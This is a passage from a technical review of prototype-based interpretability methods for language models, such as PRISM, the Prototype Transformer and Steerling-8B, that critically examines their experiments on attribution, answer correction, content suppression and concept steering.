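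The test would have been feasible, since Heo and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a model of about the same size. Their results give some support for using EK-FAC as a reference. Across the compression methods and storage sizes they tried, agreement with EK-FAC's highest-ranked examples correlated at 0.95 with success at predicting retraining results. But all of those methods approximate the full model's gradients, so the correlation may not hold for scores computed only through prototypes.

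Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give reasons for more caution about EK-FAC. They taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time when one document stated each fact, but it found only 45% of the right documents when 50 did. The second result is more relevant to real training data, which repeats most facts many times.

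They traced much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, so a token predicted with 99% confidence barely affects the document's score, even when it states the fact in question. They used a loss without this factor and scored each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. Then they removed the top-ranked documents from a second dataset and retrained. With both changes to EK-FAC, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 30% to 46%, so the standard version had missed many influential documents. Most of the gain came from the new loss, since the choice of tokens changed the drop by at most six points. PRISM's records probably have the same weakness, because $W^\top\pi-W_y$ also approaches zero when the prototypes predict the right token confidently.

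PRISM's prototypes are in the last layer, which may be another handicap. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, comparing documents by their final-layer representations worked poorly throughout, though they used one vector per document, whereas PRISM compares individual tokens. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that in classifiers, the last-layer gradients of different examples are too similar. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute that argument in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, but they favor the middle attention layers rather than the last layer.

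Attribution through interpretable directions can nevertheless pass a retraining test. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the query's gradient with the gradient of a direction inside a finished model, such as one for "evil" behavior. They fine-tuned a model on data that was half harmful, removed the most influential examples and trained again. This reduced the behavior more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Measuring only how far each example's hidden states point along the direction was 20 times faster. That worked well when the harmful data resembled the behavior they tested, but it sometimes failed completely when the harm came from mistakes in math problems. Ley and Adebayo's similarity-based credit could fail in the same way, because a text can influence an output that it doesn't resemble.

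### Correcting answers by reweighting prototypes

Ley and colleagues next tested whether the prototypes contain information that the model fails to use. They froze a PRISM model with 1.6 billion parameters and fitted a small controller for each multiple-choice test. The controller adds a correction to the model's score for each answer. This correction is a weighted sum of features of the active prototypes, with weights learned from the test's training questions. The researchers chose among settings using a held-back part of those questions and measured accuracy on separate ones.

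For comparison, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same model's final hidden states and gave its features the same kind of controller. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, as many as PRISM had prototypes, and 32 of them were active at a time.

| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | 43.24% | 43.37% |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | 37.20% | 34.20% |
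| ARC Challenge | 30.38% | 31.50% | 29.44% |
| ARC Easy | 54.88% | 61.27% | 56.58% |
| Average | 40.58% | 43.30% | 40.90% |

The prototype controller gained 2.72 points on average and the autoencoder controller 0.32, although the autoencoder controller did slightly better on HellaSwag. More than half of the prototype controller's total gain came from ARC Easy, and without that test its average gain is 1.5 points. The average excludes tests with two possible answers, where neither controller helped consistently. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so a two-point gain on it means ten more correct answers.

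The comparison doesn't show that prototypes are better than sparse features in general. The autoencoder learned from only 10 million tokens, while the prototypes learned alongside the model from 10 billion. Testing a controller that uses the raw hidden state would also help separate the value of prototypes from the value of having practice questions with answers.

#### The incandescent bulb

In one OpenBookQA question, an incandescent bulb's filament gives light similar to an LED bulb's, but more of something else. PRISM chose "white light" without the controller, but chose the correct answer, "heat", with it. The controller turned down prototype 10307, which favors "color", "tint" and "bright", and turned up two prototypes that favor "electricity", "energy" and "heat".

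Suppose, using invented numbers, the model scores "white light" at −4.0 and "heat" at −4.5. If the controller subtracts 0.6 from the first for its color prototype and adds 0.3 to the second for its electricity prototypes, the scores become −4.6 and −4.2, and the answer changes from "white light" to "heat".

Training passages near the boosted prototypes explain that such bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. The controller never used these passages. Ley and colleagues retrieved them afterwards to check the correction, and nothing shows that the model learned the fact from them.

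The explanation may also make the correction look better reasoned than it was. A controller has one set of weights for a whole test, so it can't favor heat just because a question is about bulbs. In another of the paper's examples, it boosted one of the same electricity prototypes to change an answer about animals' skin from "humidity" to "heat". It may partly have learned that "heat" is often the right answer in this test. The prototypes usefully reveal that possibility, but a reader could easily conclude from the retrieved passages that the model had recalled some physics.

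### Turning down sexual content

For the suppression experiment, Ley and colleagues searched the tokens that each prototype favors for sexual keywords and selected 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. Whenever the model generated a token, they added a correction to its logits:

$$\Delta\ell_t=-5\sum_{i\in S}\tilde a_{t,i}\,Wp_i$$

$S$ is the selected set, and $\tilde a_{t,i}$ is a prototype's activation before PRISM discards all but the strongest activations. The test compared 50,000 pairs of texts, generated with and without the correction from the same prompts and random seeds. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, scored each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and for writing quality. The average sexual content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Writing quality hardly changed, at 1.010 and 1.003.

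The correction does more than remove the prototypes. If an active prototype adds 2 points to a word's logit, a factor of −1 would cancel that contribution, but −5 subtracts 10 points, for a net contribution of −8. The correction also includes prototypes that were too weak to be active and so contributed nothing to the original prediction. It steers the model away from words that these prototypes favor, but leaves in place everything the backbone learned from the data. Ley and colleagues' description of suppression as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the training data is therefore imprecise.

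#### What the judge measured

| Score without suppression | Texts | Scored 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0, little or no sexual content | 17,170 | 15,110 (88%) |
| 1, clearly about sexuality but restrained | 32,275 | 26,754 (83%) |
| 2, explicit | 555 | 475 (86%) |

Only 555 of the original texts were explicit. Nearly all the improvement came from texts that scored 1, a category that includes clinical and policy discussion. The experiment therefore mainly shows that suppression steers the model away from sexuality as a subject. This could be a serious problem for a service that also answers questions about sexual health.

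Ley and colleagues emphasize that the average score for the 555 explicit texts fell from 2 to 0.144 after suppression. But suppressed texts scored about the same whatever the original had scored, so picking the worst originals guarantees a large fall. A second unsuppressed sample from the same prompts would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

Selecting prototypes by keyword can include some that aren't specifically about sexual content. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 86 prototypes concern gender or demographics. One favors "woman", "girl", "transgender" and "lesbian" as well as "sex", so turning it down could distort ordinary writing about women or gay people. Keyword selection could also miss prototypes that support sexual content through euphemism or context.

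The writing score might not reveal such damage. A score of 1 means understandable but awkward, and the small model's writing was already at that level. In one example, suppression changed the text from explicit images to a confused discussion of camera modes, and both versions scored 1. Quality did fall sharply at a factor of −20, so the judge could detect severe damage. Human ratings and tests on ordinary prompts, including medical ones, would make the comparison more convincing.

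### Causes of the output or labels for it?

Prototypes cause the output in the sense that changing a prototype's contribution changes the logits, whereas a label attached after a prediction has no effect on it. The experiments confirm this, but the arithmetic already guaranteed it. Subtracting five times the token scores of a random vector would also change the text.

The outputs mostly changed in the direction that the prototypes' favored words suggest. Turning down prototypes for sexual words reduced sexual content, and boosting a prototype for "cancer" and "disease" produced a passage about smoking and cancer. This supports using the list of favored words to predict what an intervention will do. It doesn't support the training passages, the other half of a prototype explanation, because these experiments don't use them, and neither do proto-lm's deletion tests.

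It is also unclear whether suppressing prototypes works better than directly penalizing the same sexual keywords, which might have reduced the judge's score just as much. Prototypes might have an advantage because their activations depend on context, so the penalty could be stronger in a sex scene than in a biology lesson. Comparing prototype suppression with a keyword penalty, and with the suppression of 86 random prototypes, would test this.

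## Can prototypes be placed deeper in the network than the output layer?

PRISM's prototypes come after all the layers that process the text, so they can't show how information passed from one word to another. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder with prototypes in every layer. It replaces attention with 32 channels per layer, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each channel has a learned vector that controls access to it. The model predicts text somewhat less well than a standard transformer of the same size. Its prototypes direct information rather than represent groups of cases, and the evidence that they correspond to concepts is mixed.

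### How a channel works

The rest of the model copies LLaMA-3, a standard decoder. Let $x_j$ be the hidden state at position $j$ as it enters a layer, and let $P_k$ be the vector for channel $k$. A write gate decides how much of the token goes into each channel:

$$w_{j,k}=\text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{x_j\cdot P_k}{\tau_w}\right)$$

The learned number $\tau_w$ controls how sharply the gate chooses. Softmax runs over the channels, so each token's 32 weights add up to 1, and a token that fits no channel well still has to write somewhere. Each channel holds a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote:

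$$m_{i,k}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}}$$

The matrix $V$ selects the information to pass on, and the discount $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, gives recent tokens more weight. At position $i$, a read gate computes a similar set of weights $r_{i,k}$ by comparing $Wx_i$ with the same vectors $P_k$. The layer then adds $U\sum_k r_{i,k}\,m_{i,k}$, scaled by a learned factor, to the hidden state. $U$, $V$ and $W$ are learned matrices.

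Each channel learns its own discount, which Yordanov and colleagues convert into a half-life, the number of tokens after which a contribution has lost half its weight:

$$t_{1/2}=-\frac{\ln 2}{\ln\beta_k}$$

This example follows the token "systems" in "fall protection systems", with two channels and invented numbers. Channel A has a discount of 0.9 and a half-life of 6.6 tokens. Channel B has a discount of 0.5 and a half-life of one token. "Fall" passes on the vector (1, 0) and writes equally to both channels. "Protection" passes on (0, 1) and writes 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

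| Channel | Weight of "fall" | Weight of "protection" | Average in the channel | Read weight at "systems" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.2 |

"Systems" receives (0.41, 0.59), so 41% of what it reads comes from "fall" and 59% from "protection". The formula divides by the total weight, so channel B supplies a full-strength average even though the two tokens wrote little to it. For the same reason, old content fades only when newer tokens displace it.

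In the trained model, the team followed channel 23 of layer 4 through a sentence that begins "which type of fall protection systems". The read gate peaked at "fall", and the write gate peaked one token later, at "protection". They found the same order in the sequences that activated each channel most. They suggest that the model reads from the channel it predicts it will need for the next word, then updates that channel once the word arrives.

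A channel's half-life is only a rough guide to what the channel does. Channels with short half-lives tended to respond to the same few words, often function words or punctuation, but the rank correlation between half-life and this repetitiveness was only −0.22. When the team sorted the channels into quarters by half-life, the third quarter was about as repetitive as the first.

### Addresses instead of reference cases

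In the Prototype Transformer, "prototype" means something different than in ProtoPNet. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021), which adds prototypes to transformer classifiers, describes prototypes as representative observations in the training set. The Prototype Transformer learns its prototype vectors $P_k$ only from the error in predicting the next token. It has neither ProtoPNet's projection nor PRISM's clustering losses, so nothing ties the vectors to training examples.

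These vectors also affect only the gate weights. The content of a channel comes from the text the model is reading, so $P_k$ works like an address. An explanation can show that "systems" drew on "protection" through a particular channel, but it can't show that the sentence resembles a case the model learned from. As with PRISM, the sentences researchers look up for a channel only illustrate it.

### Cost and quality

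Yordanov and colleagues trained their largest models on about 250 million tokens of educational web text, a fortieth of the amount in PRISM's main comparison. The table compares the Prototype Transformer with a LLaMA-style model of the same depth and width. Mamba and DeltaNet are two other alternatives to attention. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the models were trained further on each task before they were tested on it. The figures in the last column are much higher because they come from smaller models trained on less text.

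| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average | Perplexity of small model, 2,048-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 25.8 | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 67.5 |

The Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 14% higher than the LLaMA-style model's, a gap similar to PRISM's worst results. The small version also made poor use of longer texts. Its disadvantage grew from 15% with a context of 256 tokens to 34% with 2,048, and its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0 when the context increased from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens.

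This is probably because attention can access every earlier token, while the channels compress the entire past into 32 averages per layer. Doubling the width of the hidden states lowered the perplexity at 2,048 tokens to 70.2, doubling the number of layers lowered it to 71.8, and doubling the number of channels lowered it only to 76.1. The team expects long contexts to hurt larger models less, but they trained their largest model on contexts of only 512 tokens.

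In return, the Prototype Transformer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. In speed tests, the Prototype Transformer became faster than the LLaMA-style model at about 32,000 tokens. That is 16 times the longest context in the perplexity tests, so there is no evidence yet that the model predicts well at the lengths where it is faster.

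When a small language model judged writing from both models, the Prototype Transformer scored 1,021 Elo points and the LLaMA-style model scored 975. That gap corresponds to the Prototype Transformer winning about 57% of comparisons. Both models write poorly, however, and in one published sample about prostate cancer, both got stuck repeating a sentence.

### Do the channels have recognizable themes?

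The largest model has 384 channels across its 12 layers. For each channel, the team collected the ten sentences that most activated its write gate and asked GPT-5.1 to name their main theme. GPT-5.1 also counted the themes and rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the main one stood out, which the team calls disentanglement. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the LLaMA-style model's attention heads, to features from sparse autoencoders trained on that model, and to random groups of sentences.

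| What the judge rated | Disentanglement | Sentences with the main theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Transformer channels | 6.52 ± 1.93 | 7.88 ± 2.25 | 3.86 ± 1.94 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest variance | 5.91 ± 1.92 | 7.86 ± 1.84 | 4.33 ± 1.82 |
| Autoencoder features active most often | 5.52 ± 1.81 | 7.47 ± 1.88 | 4.68 ± 1.82 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 ± 1.28 | 6.69 ± 1.84 | 5.02 ± 1.55 |
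| Random sentences | 3.20 ± 1.02 | 4.03 ± 1.78 | 6.97 ± 1.28 |

The channels score clearly higher than random sentences, but their lead over the autoencoder features is small compared with the spread of scores. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen channel would outscore a randomly chosen high-variance feature about 59% of the time.

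The choice of features may also matter. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, but the judge rated only 32 per layer. Yordanov and colleagues think this selection favored the autoencoders. It could equally have hurt them, because features active in many contexts are likely to be vague, and the most frequent features did score lower than the most variable ones. It would be useful to rate a random sample of features as well.

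A high score doesn't require an interesting concept either. Under the judge's instructions, shared punctuation counts as a theme. One channel in the first layer responds to contractions such as "don't" and "can't", and one near the end, which scored 9, responds to dates and historical periods. A channel in the middle scored 4. The judge counted seven themes in that channel, and the best description it could find was educational or expository text.

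The team argues that averaging encourages each channel to specialize, because two unrelated meanings in one channel would blur together. But with only 32 channels for everything a layer must pass on, some sharing is hard to avoid, and the judge found almost four themes per channel on average. The team warns that some prototypes still have several meanings and that readers should treat the labels as approximations.

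### Disabling a channel

A more direct test is to disable a channel and see which predictions change. The team chose a channel in the tenth layer that responds to words such as "women" and "girls", another that responds to "man" and "boy", and a control with no clear gender theme. They blocked each channel's write gate in turn and measured the probability of "women" where it was the next word. The table gives the changes relative to the original probability.

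| Subject of the sentence | Original probability | "Female" channel blocked | "Male" channel blocked | Control blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in sports | 3.21% | −16.60% | +16.95% | +2.30% |
| Science and technology | 4.24% | +1.43% | +7.09% | +0.35% |
| Protection from violence | 13.54% | −2.29% | −1.03% | −0.22% |
| Leadership roles | 10.14% | +3.45% | +2.20% | +0.49% |
| Climate change | 11.87% | −1.65% | −2.61% | −0.32% |

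The 16.6% drop is a fall in probability from 3.21% to 2.68%, about half a percentage point. It occurred in the sentence that had activated the female channel most strongly. In the other four sentences, which a language model wrote for the test, the average change was close to zero. Blocking the read gate in the sports sentence raised the probability of "women" by 7.57%. If the channel simply stored the idea of femaleness for later use, blocking either gate should have lowered that probability.

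The best evidence comes from a channel for New Zealand. Blocking its write gate lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 21.5% after "Abel Tasman named New" and by at least 2% in the others.

Results for COVID-19 were much less consistent. The team trained three models from different random starting points and found a channel for the pandemic in each. In the original model, blocking this channel changed the probability of "COVID" by no more than 2.3% in either direction. In one of the others, the change ranged from a fall of 22% to a rise of 27%. The paper's summary gives only the 22% fall as the largest effect, because it uses the most negative result for each sentence. A channel for the same theme can therefore appear in every training run without having the same function each time.

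Blocking a channel usually changed the sentence's perplexity by less than 1%. Yordanov and colleagues take this as a sign that their edits are precise. But the intended effect was also small in most of the gender sentences, which makes the small side effects weaker evidence of precision.

They also tested whether the channels make the model less sensitive to harmless changes such as typos and synonyms. They measured how much its next-token probabilities shifted between the original and altered versions of a sentence, then measured again after forcing the altered version to use the original's gate weights, which they call clamping. Clamping reduced the average shift for five of the seven kinds of change, most clearly for punctuation, where it fell from 0.398 to 0.322. But when they averaged the relative reductions for individual sentence pairs, only synonyms (1.3%) and typos (0.1%) showed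 any benefit.

They conclude that the prototypes contribute to robustness overall. But even where clamping worked, it seems more likely that the altered gate weights had been helping to pass on the disturbance.

### Named concepts at a larger scale

Madsen and colleagues decided what the concepts in Steerling-8B should mean before they trained it. The concepts sit between the last hidden state and the language-model head, so they are no deeper in the network than PRISM's prototypes. The model is much larger than the Prototype Transformer, with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion training tokens. It also generates text differently, by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, although the team tested the same concept layer on small ordinary decoders.

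To build the library, they had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags by meaning and had a language model name the groups. This produced 33,732 named concepts. A smaller model then labeled the training text, passage by passage. Since these labels don't say which word expresses a concept, training uses the probability that at least one token does:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t})$$

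Here $k_{c,t}$ is the model's estimate of the probability that concept $c$ is present at token $t$. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability that the passage contains the concept is 64%.

Eight annotators saw the words most typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. Across 34 concepts, the library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings suggest that the library's names describe the words well, but the model could still use a concept more broadly than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

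Steerling-8B also has 101,196 concepts without predefined names, which learn what the named ones miss. After the main training stages, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the size of the logits on average. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a logit, unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1, this combined share would be 90%, but named concepts would account for only 10%.

It is uncertain how much accuracy the model loses by using concepts at this size, because the comparison includes no identical model without them. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, between Llama 2 7B at 48.2% and Llama 3 8B at 60.0%, and all the other models in the comparison had at least twice as much training compute. In matched experiments with smaller models, the team found a small penalty that did not change with scale.

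In one experiment, the team steered the model toward a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states before the concept layer. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the vector was added, and the team links this failure to rarer concepts. Further training on such additions taught the model to respond to them immediately. In a controlled comparison, this training improved fluency from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2, while the score for expressing the concept rose only from 1.21 to 1.24. The model may therefore need extra training before a vector with a clear meaning at the output has the same effect deeper in the network.

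The Prototype Transformer needs no labels and shows which earlier words each token drew on in every layer. However, its prototypes don't have meanings fixed in advance, and its logits can't be split exactly because later layers transform each channel's output. Steerling-8B keeps the exact split and has concept names that people can check, but it needs a labeled training set and doesn't show how the layers below computed a concept. Neither design keeps the link between a prototype and a group of real training cases.

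Yordanov and colleagues propose aligning the channels of a trained model with concepts that people care about, which would bring the two designs closer. There are 384 channels and a library of more than 33,000 concepts, so someone would have to choose which few concepts get a channel.

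## Can prototypes be extracted from a finished language model?

PRISM, the Prototype Transformer and Steerling-8B all required training a new language model. Most people who want an explanation already have a model. They can fit a layer of prototypes to it, group its hidden states, or train a second model to imitate its answers. Each approach produces what looks like a prototype explanation, but the prototypes may describe a different network from the one that gave the answer.

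| Approach | Source of the prototype vectors | Role in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a prototype layer | The model's last hidden states | Part of an exact sum of logits |
| Group hidden states | The model's hidden states at a chosen layer | None, unless researchers add or remove them |
| Train a surrogate | Sentence vectors from a separate encoder | None |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | Directions that rebuild the model's hidden states | None, unless researchers substitute the rebuilt states |

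### Fitting PRISM's output layer to a trained model

Ley and colleagues tried the first approach on a decoder with 124 million parameters, already trained to write children's stories. They inserted PRISM's prototype layer, with 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time, before the language-model head. In the simplest version, they froze the transformer's 12 layers and trained only the prototypes and the head. In another, they also trained a small adapter that could adjust the last hidden state. They ran both versions with and without PRISM's clustering losses.

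In the results table, "share" is the fraction of the support for the correct token that comes from prototypes. If the prototypes add 7 points to that token's logit and the residual adds 3, the share is 0.7. The last column is the average cosine similarity between a hidden state and its nearest prototype.

| Version | Cross-entropy | Share | Grounding | Similarity to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
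| Frozen, no clustering | 1.227 | 0.671 | 0.338 | 0.264 |
| Frozen, clustering | 1.227 | 0.683 | 0.358 | 0.271 |
| Adapter, no clustering | 1.249 | 0.597 | 0.266 | 0.229 |
| Adapter, clustering | 1.248 | 0.671 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Adapter, only $\mathcal L_{R_1}$ | 1.249 | 0.722 | 0.473 | 0.264 |
| PRISM from scratch | 1.251 | 0.941 | 0.987 | 0.869 |

The fitted models predicted the next token about as well as PRISM trained from scratch. This is little evidence of how good the prototypes are, because the residual makes up for whatever they miss. The share is better evidence. It was 0.60 to 0.72, which shows that the fitted prototypes accounted for a good part of each prediction.

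The fitted models' prototypes were poor examples of hidden states, though. The best grounding, 0.473, corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees between a prototype and the nearest hidden state, compared with 9 degrees for PRISM trained from scratch. If a hidden state is the sum of 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length, its cosine similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$. The fitted models' figures in the last column, 0.229 to 0.317, are close to this. Their prototypes therefore seem to be components that add up to a hidden state, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder, rather than examples that resemble it.

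Projecting a finished model's prototypes onto real hidden states would immediately raise grounding to 1 without changing the predictions. The share would probably fall, so the figure of 0.473 partly reflects how training balanced clustering against reconstruction. Bringing every hidden state close to some prototype is harder, because the hidden states of ordinary language models are only loosely grouped.

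#### Does training have to shape the backbone?

Ley and colleagues also looked for the prototypes' structure in earlier layers. They sampled pairs of token positions and recorded whether the two positions shared an active prototype in the PRISM model trained from scratch. Then they tested how well the similarity of the positions' hidden states in a given layer predicted this. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every pair with a shared prototype was more similar than every pair without one.

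PRISM's score rose from 0.718 at layer 10 to 0.939 at the output, while the ordinary model's rose from 0.296 to 0.597. The clustering losses apply only to the last hidden state, but their gradients pass back through the transformer, so training can change the earlier layers too. A prototype layer added to a frozen model leaves those layers unchanged. Ley and colleagues conclude that training the backbone and the prototypes together produces the cleanest prototypes.

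The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because it scores both models against PRISM's prototypes, and nothing in the ordinary model's training encouraged its hidden states to group around another model's prototypes. PRISM's high score at the output is also nearly guaranteed, because the last hidden state determines which prototypes are active. The score at layer 10 is better evidence that training also affected earlier layers. Using the fitted model's own active prototypes would have been a fairer test of whether the ordinary model's hidden states form their own groups.

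Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained matching sparse autoencoders on the last hidden states of each model, then replaced those states with the autoencoders' reconstructions. Cross-entropy rose by 0.262 for PRISM, 0.332 for a version without clustering and 0.470 for the ordinary model. PRISM's hidden states are easier to rebuild from a few vectors, as its reconstruction loss trains them to be.

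All of these results come from one small model that writes children's stories, and no one seems to have published the same test on a larger one. Ley and colleagues also didn't try the obvious compromise of briefly training the whole transformer with the clustering losses. This might take far less compute than training from scratch, but the prototypes would explain a slightly different model from the original.

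### Grouping hidden states around real examples

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups the hidden states of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the models. The method goes through hidden states one at a time and subtracts a shared offset from each. If a state's direction is close enough to an existing exemplar's, the state joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar, stored with the prompt that produced it. Every region therefore has a real case at its center, as in ProtoPNet after projection.

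The result depends on the order of the text. Suppose three states lie at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees and the limit is 25 degrees. If the state at 0 degrees comes first, the one at 20 joins it and the one at 40 starts a second region. If the state at 20 degrees comes first, all three fall in one region. Rumbelow found that large regions whose members point in similar directions changed least when the text was shuffled. A user can therefore identify the least stable regions and set them aside after building the collection once.

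To test whether the regions correspond to recognizable concepts, Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". The test uses labeled texts to pick the region that best detects each concept, then scores that region on separate texts. The score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't.

| Detector | Average score |
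|---|---|
| Average of each region's members, 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Exemplars of the same regions | 0.832 |
| Average of each region's members, 18,674 regions | 0.930 |
| Exemplars of the same regions | 0.914 |
| Best sparse-autoencoder feature for each concept | 0.911 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.931 |
| Linear classifier trained on hidden states | 0.946 |

With 5,796 regions, using a real case instead of an average lowered the score by 0.105. This is a rough estimate, probably too high, of how much projection could lower the score in a large model. An exemplar is the first state to arrive and may lie near the edge of its region, whereas projection would choose the real state closest to the prototype. With smaller regions, the difference shrank to 0.016. These scores should also be interpreted with caution, because the word-count result shows that vocabulary alone identifies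 most of these concepts.

#### Does the group explain the answer?

A region describes where a hidden state lies, but that position may have little to do with the model's answer. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* by removing a group's direction and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. Their method trains a small encoder, a set of vectors called a codebook, and a decoder on frozen last-layer hidden states. The encoder adjusts each state slightly, the nearest codebook vector replaces it, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the original state. States that share a codebook vector form a group, and the average of their encoded versions is the group's prototype.

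| Task | RoBERTa | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.726 | 0.028 | 0.195 |
| Film reviews | 0.493 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| Toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.123 | 0.168 |

Removing the direction had a large effect on RoBERTa, an encoder already fine-tuned for each task. Fine-tuning probably groups texts by their correct label, so the group nearly determines the answer. The effect was much smaller on Llama and Qwen, decoders that answered from a prompt without fine-tuning on the task. The codebook did better than k-means in five of the six decoder comparisons, so the weak results are not simply due to crude grouping. The group that a chatbot's last hidden state belongs to seems to explain only a small part of its answer.

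### Prototypes for steering and prompting

Some researchers use prototypes from finished models to change the output and treat explanation as a side benefit. In *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, Kayan and Zhang (2025) wanted a model to reason better without being instructed to. They gave Llama-3-8B each training problem twice, once with "Let's think step by step" and once without. For each problem, they took the layer 16 hidden state at the last token and subtracted the state without the phrase from the state with it. They then clustered these differences with k-means and used the centroids $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ as prototypes.

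For a new problem with hidden state $h$, they project $h$ onto each prototype, add up the projections and add a multiple of the sum to $h$:

$$h' = h+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{h\cdot\mu_j}{\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2}\,\mu_j$$

On grade-school math problems without the extra instruction, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Adding the average difference, which is the same vector for every problem, gave 74%. With the same kind of prompt, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 41.8% on a geometry task but didn't change on a rhyming task. With a larger model and a prompt that discouraged reasoning, accuracy on a 16-question physics test rose by 6.2 points, which is one more correct answer.

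Kayan and Zhang interpret the prototypes as different reasoning strategies, but the evidence for this is weak. The prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees apart. If they all pointed in the same direction, the formula would add one vector, with a strength that depends on the problem. This adjustable strength could explain the advantage over the fixed average, and running the method with one prototype would test that.

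They also rescaled the prototypes to length 1 and concluded from the unchanged accuracy that direction matters more than length. However, accuracy could not have changed, because the formula divides out each prototype's length. Three language models named the groups after reading 50 questions from each, so the names can describe types of problem but aren't evidence of how Llama solved them.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a simpler version, with one prototype for desired behavior and one for undesired behavior. Each is an average of activations in an attention head. The method classifies the model's current state by its similarity to the two prototypes, and uses the difference between them as the steering vector. In both papers, the prototypes come from the target model's own representations, but neither method divides the model's original answer into contributions from similar cases.

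#### Examples in the prompt

*ProtoCode* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) uses prototypes to choose examples for a prompt. It starts with 75,000 problems and solutions in nine programming languages, and the target model converts each into a vector. A small separate network then compresses these vectors and learns one prototype for each language. The prompt includes the real problem nearest to each prototype, with its solution.

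Bodla and Yang tested six models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and counted a task as solved if one of ten attempts passed its tests. Prototype examples raised the share of solved tasks by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, though the best models reached only 12.2%. Examples chosen by other methods often gave worse results than using none, which supports their point that the choice of examples matters. However, Llama-3.2-1B solved 6.1% of tasks with examples chosen for diversity, compared with 5.8% with prototypes.

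These examples can affect the output because the model reads them, but that doesn't make them cases on which the model relied when it learned to program. Their influence on each part of the generated code is also unclear. Bodla and Yang measure it with the gradient of a dot product between the prototypes' combined vector $z_a$ and a token's vector $z_w$:

$$\frac{\partial (z_a\cdot z_w)}{\partial z_w}=z_a$$

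This formula's result doesn't depend on the token, so it would give every token the same score. But the reported scores are higher for functions and data structures than for error handling, so the differences must come from a calculation that the formula doesn't describe.

### A surrogate with prototypes of its own

The approaches so far require access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give users. ProtoSurE, a surrogate designed by Wei and colleagues, can imitate a model from its answers. The designers collect texts and the target model's classification of each one, and no correct labels are necessary. ProtoSurE then processes a text in three steps:

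1. It splits the text into sentences.
2. A separate pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector. Where the target model's internals are available, scores for how strongly each word influenced the target help determine the word's weight.
3. ProtoSurE computes the cosine similarity between each sentence and each prototype. A linear layer converts the similarities into class scores, which it adds up over the sentences.

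The prototypes start as k-means centers of the training sentences. Training moves them so that ProtoSurE's answers match the target model's. Two smaller losses keep each prototype near a training sentence and discourage duplicates. The nearest training sentence illustrates each prototype.

In the paper's hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, which adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02, compared with 0.45 for the negative class. Wei and colleagues gave the same similarities for the staff and breakfast sentences in an earlier version of the paper, even though the wording of those sentences was different. The numbers are therefore probably illustrative and not from an actual run.

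#### How well it imitates the target

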